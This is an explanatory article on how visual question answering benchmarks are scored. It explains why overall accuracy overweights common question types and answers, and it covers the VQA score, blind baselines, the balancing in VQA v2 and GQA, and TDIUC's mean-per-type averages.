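# Why overall accuracy misleads in visual question answering, and the metrics proposed to replace it

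## How visual question answering is scored, and why common questions dominate the score

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image or video. Typical questions are "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?", "How many bikes are there?" and "Is this man crying?", all taken from *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015). *VQA* introduced the first large dataset for the task, with about 614,000 questions on some 205,000 photographs and answers from ten people for every question.

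Visual question answering could let a blind person ask what a photograph shows. It also covers much of computer vision, since a question can require recognising an object, counting, naming a colour or working out where something is. This breadth makes results hard to summarise. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with reference answers) mixes easy questions with hard ones and common questions with rare ones, but researchers have usually reported a single score for all of them.

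### From a fixed list of answers to free text

Early systems picked an answer from a list rather than composing one. Agrawal and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent answers in their data, treated each as an answer class (such as "two" or "red"), and trained a neural network to choose a class given the image and the question. The list covered 82.67 percent of the answers people had given. The system could not get a question right if the right answer was not on the list.

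Current models write their answers word by word, and no list confines them. The scoring rules, however, date from the earlier arrangement.

### The two standard scores

Simple accuracy gives an answer 1 if it exactly matches the text of the reference answer and 0 otherwise, then averages these scores over all questions. Kafle and Kanan (2016) point out in *Visual Question Answering*, a survey of the field, that this method penalizes "dog" as heavily as "zebra" when the reference answer is "dogs".

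Agrawal and colleagues softened the rule by using all ten human answers. Their measure, usually known as the VQA score, gives an answer

score = min(n/3, 1),

where n is the number of human annotators who gave the same answer. Three matches earn full marks, two earn 0.67 and one earns 0.33. The official calculation has a further wrinkle: it averages the formula over the ten ways of leaving one annotator out, so that a machine faces nine reference answers, as a human annotator does. That turns the marks for one, two and three matches into 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and a system needs four matches for a full mark.

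The rule allows for honest disagreement, but even before scores are averaged, it is more lenient on yes/no questions, which are very common, than on "why" questions, which are rare. Kafle and Kanan found that for more than 13 percent of yes/no questions, more than three annotators said "yes" and more than three said "no", so either answer earned full marks. Answering "yes" to every yes/no question scored 71 percent, although "yes" was the majority answer to only 58 percent of them. For over 59 percent of "why" questions, fewer than three annotators gave exactly the same answer, so no answer could earn full marks.

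Free-text answers add another distortion, because both scores compare strings. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) argues that exact matching suited models that could adapt to the distribution of the test answers, and so presumably to their wording. A general-purpose model has not adapted in this way. In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on VQA v2, the successor to the 2015 dataset, and asked it for short answers where possible. The official scoring code gave it 32 percent, which rose to 88 percent after people corrected the marking.

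The share of rejected answers that are actually acceptable varies with the kind of answer. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) audited more than 37,000 answers that official scoring had marked wrong, such as "Air France" where the reference was "Airfrance". They found that 36.4 percent of the rejected answers consisting of text read off the image were acceptable, as were 39.2 percent of the rejected lists and other composite answers. The share was lowest for numbers, dates and yes/no answers. A modern model's accuracy on a given kind of question therefore depends partly on how many ways there are to phrase a right answer.

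### Overall accuracy as a weighted average

Overall accuracy is the share of all test questions answered correctly, each question counting equally. It sounds neutral, but it contains a weighting. Sort the questions into question types, classes of questions that ask for the same kind of thing, such as counting or colour. Let the test contain N questions, of which N_t belong to type t, and let a_t be the system's accuracy on that type. The number of correct answers of type t is N_t × a_t, so

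overall accuracy = Σ (N_t / N) × a_t.

Overall accuracy weights each question type's accuracy by that type's share of the questions. The same identity holds for the VQA score if a_t is the average score on type t.

The alternative is to give every type the same weight: compute accuracy for each type, add the results and divide by the number of types. Statisticians call this a macro average. Take an invented test of 1,000 questions and two models:

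| | Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence ("Is there a dog?") | 800 | 90% | 85% |
| Colour ("What colour is the car?") | 150 | 60% | 66% |
| Position ("What is left of the lamp?") | 50 | 10% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 1,000 | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Mean per type | | 53.3% | 67.0% |

Model A answers 815 questions correctly and Model B answers 804, so A has the higher overall accuracy. But A gets only 10% of the position questions right, while B gets 50%. That 40-point lead gives B only 20 more correct answers, because there are just 50 position questions. A leads by only 5 points on presence, but this gives it 40 more correct answers because there are 800 presence questions. If the three question types are weighted equally, B leads by almost 14 points.

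Researchers in object recognition had already adopted averages of this kind because their test sets also contained far more images of some categories than of others. Kafle and Kanan argued in their survey that VQA researchers should do the same, and they later built a dataset around the idea, with a metric called mean per type (MPT).

Which model is better depends on what is being measured. Overall accuracy estimates the chance of a right answer to a question drawn the way the test questions were drawn, so if users ask about presence four times out of five, Model A will serve them slightly better. The mean per type measures breadth, but it is less precise when some types have few questions. With only 50 position questions, the standard error of Model B's mean per type is about 2.7 points, against 1.2 for its overall accuracy. That hardly matters for a 14-point lead, but many published differences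 between models are much smaller.

The equal-weight average also depends on how the question types are divided. If "presence" is split into ten types (animals, vehicles, furniture and so on) and every answer stays the same, Model A's mean rises to 80.8 percent, against 80.5 for Model B, which reverses the ranking again. An equal-weight average replaces the weights that the question writers produced by accident with weights that somebody chose, which is an improvement only if the list of types is sensible.

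### Skew in types, in answers and in concepts

The invented test has a skewed mix of question types, and the mean per type shows this. Real test sets are skewed in two other ways that the mean per type does not show.

Within a question type, one answer can be much more common than the others. Suppose that the answer is "yes" for 640 of the 800 presence questions and "no" for the other 160. Model A could reach its 90 percent by getting every "yes" question and half of the "no" questions right, as a strong bias towards "yes" would produce. Model B could reach 85 percent by answering 85 percent of each group correctly. Accuracy on the type favours A. To see the difference, one has to compute accuracy separately for each answer and average the results, which gives A 75 percent and B 85 percent.

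Questions can also be unevenly distributed across concepts. A concept is a thing, attribute or relation that a question or its answer is about, such as "zebra". Model B misses 96 of the 640 "yes" questions. Those misses might be scattered across concepts, or they might include every question about a zebra. Accuracy on presence questions and accuracy on "yes" questions are the same in both cases, because both scores pool zebras with dogs and chairs. Only a score broken down by concept distinguishes the two cases.

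The objects named in a question can also give away its answer, even when the benchmark's answers are balanced overall. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined questions from CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual skills, that ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and bookcases in none of 42. Anyone who has noticed this pattern can answer nearly all of those questions from the names of the objects.

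### How skewed the first large dataset was

In the 2015 dataset, "yes" made up 22.82 percent of all answers and "no" made up 15.35 percent, according to the appendix of *VQA* (2015). The next most frequent answer, "2", made up 3.22 percent, and a long tail followed. The imbalance was often worse within question types. Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, report that "yes" was the correct answer to 79 percent of questions beginning "Is there a".

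Agrawal and colleagues published each type's share of the questions next to the accuracy of a simple model, first given only the question and then given the image too. A selection, in percent, with the scores of people who could see the image:

| Question begins | Share of questions | Model, question only | Model, question and image | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many | 10.28 | 43.78 | 40.33 | 86.32 |
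| Is the | 10.16 | 70.76 | 69.87 | 95.67 |
| What color | 8.98 | 33.37 | 43.53 | 86.06 |
| Where | 2.90 | 16.21 | 23.49 | 43.56 |
| Why | 1.20 | 16.24 | 13.94 | 21.50 |
| What sport | 0.81 | 37.96 | 81.12 | 95.59 |
| What animal | 0.53 | 23.12 | 59.70 | 92.51 |

The image did not help this model at all on two of the largest question types. It helped a lot on questions about sports and animals, but a 43-point gain on 0.81 percent of the questions adds only about a third of a point to overall accuracy.

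Kafle and Kanan made the same argument with a calculation that later work often repeats. Raising accuracy on questions that begin with "Is" or "Are" by 15 points would add over 5 points to the overall score, while answering every "Why" and "Where" question correctly would add 4.1. The overall score weights each question type by its share of the test, so a 15-point gain yields 5 points overall if "Is" and "Are" questions make up a third of the test. "Why" and "Where" questions have a combined share of 4.1 percent in the table, so a system would gain the full 4.1 points only if it started from zero on them. If the simple model in the table had matched people on both types, its overall score would have risen by about 0.7 points, so research groups had little reason to work on these questions.

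### Blind baselines and language priors

A blind baseline is a model that answers without seeing the image. Its score indicates how much of a test can be solved by guessing. On the 2015 dataset, answering "yes" to every question scored 29.66 percent, and giving the most popular answer for each question type scored 37.54 percent. A neural network trained on the full wording of the questions, without images, reached 50.39 percent. The best model that Agrawal and colleagues built, which also used the image, reached 57.75 percent on the same questions. By this comparison, the image added about 7 points. Most of that gain came from questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number; on yes/no questions, the image added 2 points.

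The blind network had learned a language prior, the distribution of answers that can be predicted from the question without the image. Some of this prior reflects the world. In their survey, Kafle and Kanan counted 73 questions asking "What color are the trees?", and the majority answer was green for 70 of them. Some of it comes from how people write questions. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) note in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that the question writers could see the picture, and people seldom ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless there is one. The answer to questions starting "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98 percent of the time. Answering "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a", without looking at the image, earned a VQA score of 87 percent.

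People asked to answer without seeing the image scored 40.81 percent, about 10 points below the blind network (on a different portion of the test set). People have more common sense than a 2015 neural network, but the network could learn from several hundred thousand training questions how often answers such as "2" or "tennis" appeared in this particular dataset.

Balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not remove such a prior. A dataset could contain equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and still have "yes" after nearly every "Is there a clock" question and "no" after most "Is the man standing" questions. In the notation Goyal and colleagues use, the overall distribution of answers, P(A), can be flat while the distribution given the question, P(A|Q), is sharply peaked. To counter this, they collected pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers.

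Blind scores remain high on many newer tests. *DatBench* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, gave 27 models of 1 to 10 billion parameters questions without the images and classed over 70 percent of VQA v2 as answerable blind. A question counts as answerable once enough models get it right, and for open-ended answers one model can be enough, so no single model need have scored 70 percent. Some blind-solvable questions, such as "What color is the toilet?", can be answered from what photographs usually show. Others need general knowledge, such as "How many stages are in the development of a mosquito?", or only arithmetic, such as how often the digit 2 occurs in the numbers from 1 to 30. But on *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark built on first-person video, a language model given only the questions and options performed at chance.

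Blind baselines also show a limit of averaging over question types. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) includes a test of 500 questions about parts and wholes. Six models scored 67 to 95 percent on it with the image and 66 to 95 percent with a plain gray square instead. If accuracy were averaged over question types, these questions would count as much as any other type while measuring almost nothing about vision.

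### Why a matching test set rewards guessing

Benchmark builders normally collect one pool of questions and split it at random into training and test data. Answer frequencies are then nearly the same in both, so relying on a language prior raises a model's test score.

According to Goyal and colleagues, "tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of the 2015 questions that began "What sport is". A system that learns this from the training data and always answers "tennis" should score about 41 percent on the matching test questions. If "tennis" were right for only 5 percent of those test questions, the system would score 5 percent. In general, the best blind strategy is to give each question its most frequent training answer, and the expected score is the frequency of that answer in the test data.

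Systems that use the image also benefit from knowing which answers are common. Suppose the pixels of a blurred photograph make frisbee twice as likely as tennis, but tennis is eight times as common in the data. Tennis is then the better answer, at odds of four to one. This reasoning is sound, but the score gives a correct answer reached this way the same credit as one based on the image alone.

A system that scores well on a dataset can do badly when the frequencies of questions and answers change. Kafle and Kanan tested the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, which had scored 83 percent on the dataset's yes/no questions, by asking it whether photographs contained a person. They asked 115,542 questions in three wordings, with "yes" and "no" each correct half the time. The system scored 47 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Image recognition could already detect people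 at the time, and Kafle and Kanan attributed the failure to bias in the training data. In a companion test, the system correctly named the sport in a picture 33.6 percent of the time when asked "What are they doing?" and 86.4 percent of the time when asked "What sport are they playing?"

More recently, Brown and colleagues distinguished between what a model knows from pretraining and what it can learn from patterns in a benchmark. They used VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos whose questions are generated from templates, and in which over half of the counting answers are "2". After they fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions made with the same templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7). A leaderboard would have shown the first gain as progress in spatial reasoning, but the second suggests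 that the model could have made nearly all of that gain without the video.

An ordinary blind test can miss this, because a model cannot exploit a benchmark's regularities without first learning them. Brown and colleagues tested a text-only model on multiple-choice questions from VSI-Bench and from MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had filtered out questions that language models could answer blind. Before training on either benchmark, the model scored 25.5 percent on VSI-Bench and 24.2 percent on MMStar, about what random choice among four options would give. After they trained it on part of each benchmark, its score on the remaining questions rose by 13.6 points for VSI-Bench and 5.4 for MMStar.

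## VQA v2 and GQA: making the answers more even

When a few answers dominate each kind of question, benchmark builders can change either the scoring or the data. VQA v2 and GQA changed the data. Both kept accuracy as the main score and were designed to make guessing less successful.

### How annotators found the balanced pairs of VQA v2

In VQA v2, most questions come with two similar images that have different answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already applied this idea to yes/no questions about clipart scenes, which annotators could rearrange until the answer changed. Photographs do not allow that, so Goyal and colleagues looked for existing photographs that would serve:

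1. They took an image, a question and its answer from the 2015 dataset.
2. An image-recognition network converted every image into a list of numbers, and the 24 images with the closest numbers became the candidates.
3. A crowd worker saw the candidates, the question and the original answer, and picked an image for which the question made sense but the answer was different. "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if the image shows a woman. If no candidate would do, the worker chose "not possible".
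4. Ten other workers answered the question about the new image, and their most common answer became the new reference answer.

This produced about 1.1 million image-question pairs, almost twice as many as before. It did not work for every question. Workers chose "not possible" for 22 percent of them, typically because the object was so small that similar images did not contain it, or because the alternative was rare, such as a banana that is not yellow. For about 9 percent of questions, the most common of the ten new answers was the same as before.

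### What the pairs did to the answers and the scores

In the original data, "2" was the right answer to 39 percent of "How many" questions. After balancing, "baseball" had slightly overtaken "tennis", other sports such as skiing and surfing had larger shares, and "yes" and "no" were much closer to even. Goyal and colleagues summarised the change with entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread. It is calculated as −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each answer, and is zero if one answer is always right and highest if all answers are equally common. Average entropy across question types rose by 56 percent. For a yes/no type, a rise of that size would turn a split of 87 to 13 into about 71 to 29, which is still far from even.

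They then tested several models on the old and the new data (scores in percent):

| Training data | Test data | Always "yes" | Question only | Simple network with image | HieCoAtt | MCB (2016 challenge winner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 27.38 | 48.21 | 54.40 | 57.09 | 60.36 |
| Old | Balanced | 24.04 | 41.40 | 47.56 | 50.31 | 54.22 |
| Balanced, same size as old | Balanced | 24.04 | 41.47 | 49.23 | 51.88 | 56.08 |
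| Balanced, all of it | Balanced | 24.04 | 43.01 | 51.62 | 54.57 | 59.14 |

The models that used the image lost 6 to 7 points on the balanced test, about as much as the blind model. Accuracy dropped most on yes/no questions, where MCB fell from 81.2 to 70.4 percent. It fell about 3 points each on number questions and questions with other answers.

Balancing made the score depend more on the image. MCB led the blind model by 12.2 points with the old data and by 16.1 with the full balanced data. Goyal and colleagues also hoped that balanced data would separate good models from those that had merely fitted the biases. These results suggest that it did so only slightly. MCB's lead over HieCoAtt grew from 3.3 points to 4.6, but the order of the models is the same in every row.

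The pairs also allow a stricter score, which gives credit only when a model is right about both images. HieCoAtt got both right in 13.5 percent of pairs after training on the old data and 17.7 percent after training on balanced data. After the balanced training, it still gave the same answer to both images in 49.4 percent of pairs. A model that is right about half the time would get both images right in about a quarter of pairs if its successes were independent, so HieCoAtt was often right about one image for a reason that made it wrong about the other. The official VQA score doesn't show this because it ignores the pairing.

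### How GQA generates its questions

Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, objected that the pairs in VQA v2 leave open-ended questions largely unbalanced. They generated their questions by program so that they could control the answers directly.

Hudson and Manning started with scene graphs, which are structured lists of the objects in an image and their relations. A graph might record that a red apple is on a white table. The graphs came from Visual Genome, an existing collection of annotated photographs, and covered about 113,000 images. They merged synonyms and removed odd or unreliable entries, which left 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations.

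A "question engine" then went through each graph and filled in templates from a set of 524. Each question has a small program behind it. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program selects the tables, keeps the white one, finds the apple on it, and reads off its colour. For questions about things that are not there, the engine chose a plausible decoy. If the graph recorded a girl eating cake, for example, the engine could ask whether she was eating ice cream. It produced 22.7 million questions in total.

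### Smoothing the answers without changing their order

Because each question has a program, Hudson and Manning could sort the questions exactly. They sorted them first by type, meaning what a question asks for, such as a material. They then divided each type by subject, such as tables, to form question groups. The engine made the answers more even within each type and each group by discarding questions.

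The supplement to *GQA* (2019) gives the procedure. Rank the answers from most to least frequent and let c_i be the share of the answer in place i. At each step, the top i answers are the head, the remaining answers are the tail, and the program discards head questions until

(c_1 + … + c_i) / (1 − (c_1 + … + c_i)) ≤ b,

where b is a limit the designers choose. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions about the material of tables have the answer "wood", and b is 2. The first step discards 400 of the wood questions, which leaves 400 against 200 for all other materials. Wood's share falls from 80 percent to 67. The program then treats the top two answers as the head, then the top three, and so on. Throughout, it keeps the ratio between each answer's frequency and the next one's within a minimum and a maximum, so that no answer overtakes the one above it.

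Hudson and Manning preserved the order of answers by frequency to keep the data realistic. Most tables are wooden, so "wood" can still be the most common answer in a smoothed group, but with a smaller lead. *COVR* (2021), a set of generated questions about real images, instead took equal numbers of questions from each template and repeatedly picked the answer used least so far.

Smoothing raised the entropy of GQA's answers by 72 percent. Further sampling by question type and the removal of near-duplicates left 1.7 million questions, less than a tenth of the original number. Discarding so many is practical only when questions take almost no effort to make. *ReasonVQA* (2025), which also preserved the order of answers by frequency, discarded a third of its questions over 20 rounds of balancing.

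### GQA's five added scores

Hudson and Manning proposed five scores to accompany accuracy. The table compares a blind network, people, and MAC, a neural network designed to reason in several steps. All figures are percentages except the distribution score, where lower is better.

| Score | What it measures | Question only | MAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers | 41.07 | 54.06 | 89.3 |
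| Consistency | Accuracy on questions whose answers follow from one the model got right | 68.68 | 81.59 | 98.4 |
| Validity | Answers of the right kind, such as a colour for a colour question | 96.39 | 96.16 | 98.9 |
| Plausibility | Answers that occur with the question's subject somewhere in the dataset | 87.30 | 84.48 | 97.2 |
| Grounding | Share of the model's attention that falls on the relevant part of the image | – | 82.24 | – |
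| Distribution | Mismatch between the model's answers and the true answers, by the chi-square statistic | 17.93 | 5.34 | – |

The distribution score is the metric most directly related to skew. Always giving the most common answer for the type of question scores 130.86, because the rare answers never appear. But the score compares only how often answers occur, so a model could do very well without any images by drawing answers at random in the right proportions.

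Consistency tests indirectly whether a model relies on skewed answers. A model that answers that an apple is red should also answer "no" when asked whether the apple is green, and a lucky guess at the first question does not guarantee a correct answer to the second. Validity and plausibility do not detect this reliance, because "wood" is a valid and plausible answer for every table, and the blind network beat MAC on both scores. Grounding measures where a model looks, not how often it gives common answers.

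### What imbalance remains

On the official VQA v2 test, answering "yes" to everything still earns 61.2 percent on yes/no questions, partly because they are scored leniently. A blind network reaches 67.0 percent on these questions, while MCB reaches 78.8 percent. For open-ended questions, the annotators only had to find a different answer, so they could replace one common answer with another.

GQA's remaining skew is easier to locate. Giving the most common answer in each question group scores 31.3 percent overall, while the blind network scores 41.1, so the wording of the questions must contain information that the groups do not capture. On questions about whether an object is present, the most common answer in the group is right only 54 percent of the time, which suggests that the smoothing worked as intended, but the blind network still gets 74.3 percent right. MAC, which also uses the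 image, gets 81.5. Questions are grouped by type and main subject, but their adjectives, relations and other objects can also help predict the answer. Some of these clues may come from how the engine chooses decoys.

A transfer experiment supports the same conclusion. After training only on VQA data, MAC scored 39.8 percent on GQA, slightly less than the blind network trained on GQA. Differences in vocabulary probably explain part of this result, but familiarity with GQA's questions evidently helped a lot.

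The problem reappeared when researchers applied GQA's method to video. *AGQA* (2021) cut 192 million questions to 3.9 million by balancing. Even after this balancing, a model called HCRN scored 37.5 percent on questions involving superlatives with the video and 36.8 percent without it.

Neither dataset gives rare question types much weight in overall accuracy. VQA v2 reuses the old questions with new images, so the mix of types can hardly change. Even if every "Why" question had been paired with a second image, the share of such questions would have risen only from 1.2 percent to about 1.35. Hudson and Manning controlled the mix of types in GQA but did not make the types equally common. Questions about relations make up 52 percent of the dataset, and questions about the whole scene, such as the weather, make up 3 percent. A ten-point gain on relation questions therefore adds 5.2 points to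 overall accuracy, while the same gain on scene questions adds 0.3. GQA has no "Why" questions, no questions about written text and no questions that need outside knowledge.

Rare answers stay rare too, since the smoothing preserves their rank. A later benchmark, GQA-OOD, therefore scores them separately.

### Should a benchmark keep the world's frequencies?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing cannot succeed and that its goal is partly wrong. Their paper is about language processing, but its examples include VQA v2 and GQA.

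They begin with a toy dataset of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the two-word combinations, and it will then fail on "not very good". Balancing every combination of words as well would leave the model nothing to learn.

The first half of this argument fits GQA well, since the blind network evidently learned patterns at a finer level than the one Hudson and Manning had balanced. The second half does not apply to visual questions, because one could in principle balance the answers for every possible wording and a model could still learn to answer from the image.

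Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that people need default assumptions. Someone who hears about an elephant and a zebra will assume that the elephant is taller, and will usually be right. By the same reasoning, a system that sees a dark, blurred table should guess that it is wooden. Hudson and Manning agree that educated guesses are legitimate, so they criticise benchmarks that deliberately change the answer frequencies between training and testing. Schwartz and Stanovsky do grant that balancing removes some misleading correlations and can help models generalise.

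Some of the answer patterns that balancing removes came from the way people wrote the questions. The answer to "Is there a clock" was usually "yes" for this reason, so removing that pattern loses no knowledge about clocks. VQA v2 also keeps many of the strongest real regularities. If no similar photograph shows a banana that is not yellow, a question about the banana's color still has only one image and a predictable answer.

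The objection also applies mainly to training data. A developer can train a model on natural frequencies, so that it learns what tables are usually made of, and then test it on balanced data. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, MCB trained this way scored 1.9 points lower than MCB trained on the same amount of balanced data. Their comparison does not include a model trained on balanced data and tested on natural data, which would show how much balancing lowers accuracy in ordinary use.

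Test data with natural answer frequencies is suited to estimating how often users will get a right answer, while test data with even frequencies is suited to measuring how well a model uses the image. GQA's answer frequencies fall between the two, so its accuracy doesn't quite measure either. Proponents of informedness, a score that gives no credit for guessing, argue that a better metric makes balancing the data unnecessary.

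### How researchers use VQA v2 and GQA now

Both benchmarks remain in use, usually with one accuracy figure each. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Google, lists VQA v2 scores of 63.9, 71.2 and 72.9 percent for three model sizes after pretraining, and 84.1, 84.9 and 85.1 percent after fine-tuning (further training on the task itself). Fine-tuning cut the gap between the smallest and largest models from 9 points to 1, but overall accuracy doesn't show how much of the gain came from reading images better and how much from learning the benchmark's usual answers. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) also gives a single VQA v2 figure per model, and *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) gives one number for GQA, 61.4, in a list of dozens.

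The two benchmarks matter less for the newest general-purpose models. For general visual questions, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses MMBench, RealWorldQA, MMStar and SimpleVQA. VQA v2 and GQA are more common in research on components and efficiency. For example, *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares image encoders by their accuracy on both.

Several groups use VQA v2 and GQA to test token pruning, which saves computation by discarding parts of the encoded image. *QCPruner* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the official accuracy on VQA v2 and plain accuracy on GQA for the older LLaVA image models. It then averages scores relative to the unpruned model over ten benchmarks. Each benchmark counts equally in that average, but common question types still dominate the scores within VQA v2 and GQA. The paper uses neither of these two benchmarks for a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL.

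Even research on answer bias tends to report plain accuracy. For example, *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) uses it to test a method for correcting such bias on 957 GQA questions, 670 of them about colours and materials. Researchers do sometimes keep the pairs in VQA v2 together. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) selects whole pairs for a cleaned-up set of yes/no questions and rejects a pair if either image is ambiguous.

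It is uncertain how much current models still guess on questions like these. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, drew 540 images and their questions from 21 benchmarks, including GQA. Six open models answered 40 to 69 percent of the original questions correctly with the image and only 5 to 9 percent without it. *DatBench* found a far higher rate of correct answers without the image on VQA v2. However, the 2026 figures pool all 21 benchmarks, and a model that declines to answer without an image also scores zero.

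Pruning experiments show more clearly what overall accuracy can miss. In *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) discarded image tokens at random, ten times per question. On GQA and similar benchmarks, more than 80 percent of examples stayed correct in at least eight of the ten trials under most settings, so those questions are little help in judging which parts of the image a method should keep. Pruning also turned some wrong answers into right ones. Li and colleagues took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 newly got right in every random trial and tested whether it could also answer them from the text alone. It could for about 45 percent of them when the trials kept 196 tokens, and for 76 percent when they kept 16. Overall accuracy counts all these new answers as successes, even though the model could have given many of them without the image.

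## TDIUC: averaging over question types and over answers

VQA v2 and GQA evened out the answers but left some question types far more common than others. In 2017, Kafle and Kanan built the Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge (TDIUC), a dataset in which every question has a labelled type, and proposed scoring models with averages that give rare types as much weight as common ones.

### Twelve question types

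TDIUC has 1,654,167 questions about 167,437 images.

| Question type | Example | Questions | Share | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | Is there a cat in the image? | 657,134 | 39.7% | 2 |
| Absurd | A question about something the image does not contain | 366,654 | 22.2% | 1 |
| Colour | What color is the man's tie? | 195,564 | 11.8% | 16 |
| Counting | How many horses are there? | 164,762 | 10.0% | 16 |
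| Object recognition | What kind of furniture is in the picture? | 93,555 | 5.7% | 385 |
| Scene | What room is this? | 66,706 | 4.0% | 83 |
| Position | What is to the left of the man on the sofa? | 38,326 | 2.3% | 1,300 |
| Sport | What are they playing? | 31,644 | 1.9% | 12 |
| Other attributes | What shape is the clock? | 28,676 | 1.7% | 625 |
| Activity | What is the girl doing? | 8,530 | 0.5% | 13 |
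| Sentiment | How is she feeling? | 2,095 | 0.1% | 54 |
| Object uses | What object can be used to break glass? | 521 | 0.03% | 187 |

Programs generated 78 percent of the questions from existing annotations of the images. If the annotations listed only one kind of furniture, for example, a program could generate a question about what kind it was. Another 360,000 questions came from older datasets. From the 2015 VQA data, Kafle and Kanan took only questions with one- or two-word answers on which at least five annotators agreed, which avoids many of the disputes over wording that affect other VQA scores.

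Templates could not produce questions about what objects are for, so volunteers wrote all 521 of them by hand, along with some of the questions about sentiment. The smallest types have so few questions because those questions took the most work to make.

### Four averages

Let T be the number of question types and a_t the accuracy on type t. The mean per type (MPT) described earlier is the arithmetic form, and Kafle and Kanan add a harmonic one:

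arithmetic MPT = (1/T) × Σ a_t

harmonic MPT = T / Σ (1/a_t).

The harmonic mean is pulled towards the lowest scores, so a model needs reasonable accuracy on every type to do well.

Neither form helps if one answer dominates a type. "Two" is the answer to over 35 percent of the counting questions, for instance. Kafle and Kanan therefore also normalise the accuracy within each type. If type t has K_t distinct answers, and a_t,k is the accuracy on questions whose right answer is k, the normalised accuracy is

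n_t = (1/K_t) × Σ a_t,k.

Replacing a_t with n_t in the two formulas gives the arithmetic and harmonic forms of the normalized mean per type (N-MPT).

Take an invented test with two question types:

| Type | Right answer | Questions | Answered correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | one | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Counting | two | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Counting | seven | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Sport | tennis | 15 | 6 | 40% |
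| Sport | surfing | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The model answers 76 of the 120 questions correctly, so its overall accuracy is 63.3 percent. It gets 70 of 100 counting questions right and 6 of 20 sport questions, or 70 and 30 percent. Averaging over the answers instead gives (90 + 50 + 10)/3 = 50 percent for counting and (40 + 0)/2 = 20 percent for sport. The four averages follow:

- Arithmetic MPT: (70 + 30)/2 = 50 percent.
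- Harmonic MPT: 2/(1/0.7 + 1/0.3) = 42 percent.
- Arithmetic N-MPT: (50 + 20)/2 = 35 percent.
- Harmonic N-MPT: 2/(1/0.5 + 1/0.2) = 28.6 percent.

A score of zero on any question type makes the harmonic mean zero. Fairly recent models can score zero on a type. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) reports that Qwen2-VL-7B scored 100 percent on questions about colour and size and 0 percent on questions about orientation. The arithmetic mean of those three scores is 67 percent and the harmonic mean is 0.

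### How the averages reorder the models

Kafle and Kanan trained and tested a range of models on TDIUC. MLP is a plain four-layer network that receives features of the image and the question. NMN assembles a network out of modules to suit each question, and RAU answers in several steps. MCB multiplies image and question features together. MCB-A adds attention, which gives more weight to the parts of the image that matter for the question, and is the design that won the 2016 VQA challenge. These are models of 2017 or earlier, so their scores are useful for seeing how the averages behave and say nothing about current systems. All figures are percentages:

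| | Question only | MLP | NMN | MCB | MCB-A | RAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.74 | 81.07 | 79.56 | 79.20 | 81.86 | 84.26 |
| Arithmetic MPT | 39.31 | 60.87 | 62.59 | 65.75 | 67.90 | 67.81 |
| Harmonic MPT | 25.93 | 42.80 | 51.87 | 58.03 | 60.47 | 59.00 |
| Arithmetic N-MPT | 21.46 | 31.36 | 34.00 | 39.81 | 42.24 | 41.04 |
| Harmonic N-MPT | 8.42 | 9.46 | 16.67 | 24.77 | 27.28 | 23.99 |

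MLP scores 1.87 points higher than MCB on overall accuracy but 4.88 points lower on arithmetic MPT. RAU has the highest overall accuracy but scores lower than MCB-A on all four averages.

Kafle and Kanan attribute MLP's high accuracy to large types such as absurd questions and object presence. The type shares show that nearly all of its advantage over MCB comes from absurd questions. MLP answers 95.96 percent of them correctly and MCB 83.44 percent. Since they make up 22.2 percent of the dataset, this difference gives MLP a lead of 2.78 points in overall accuracy. MLP's small leads on presence and counting add 0.28 points, and MCB's leads on the other nine types subtract 1.23. MLP therefore leads by about 1.8 points, close to the published figure. Without the absurd questions, MCB would lead by about 1.2 points.

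RAU's lead over MCB-A in overall accuracy also comes from the absurd questions. RAU scores 11.26 points higher on them, which adds 2.50 points to its overall accuracy, slightly more than its whole lead of 2.40. Without the absurd questions, overall accuracy would rank both pairs of models the same way as arithmetic MPT does.

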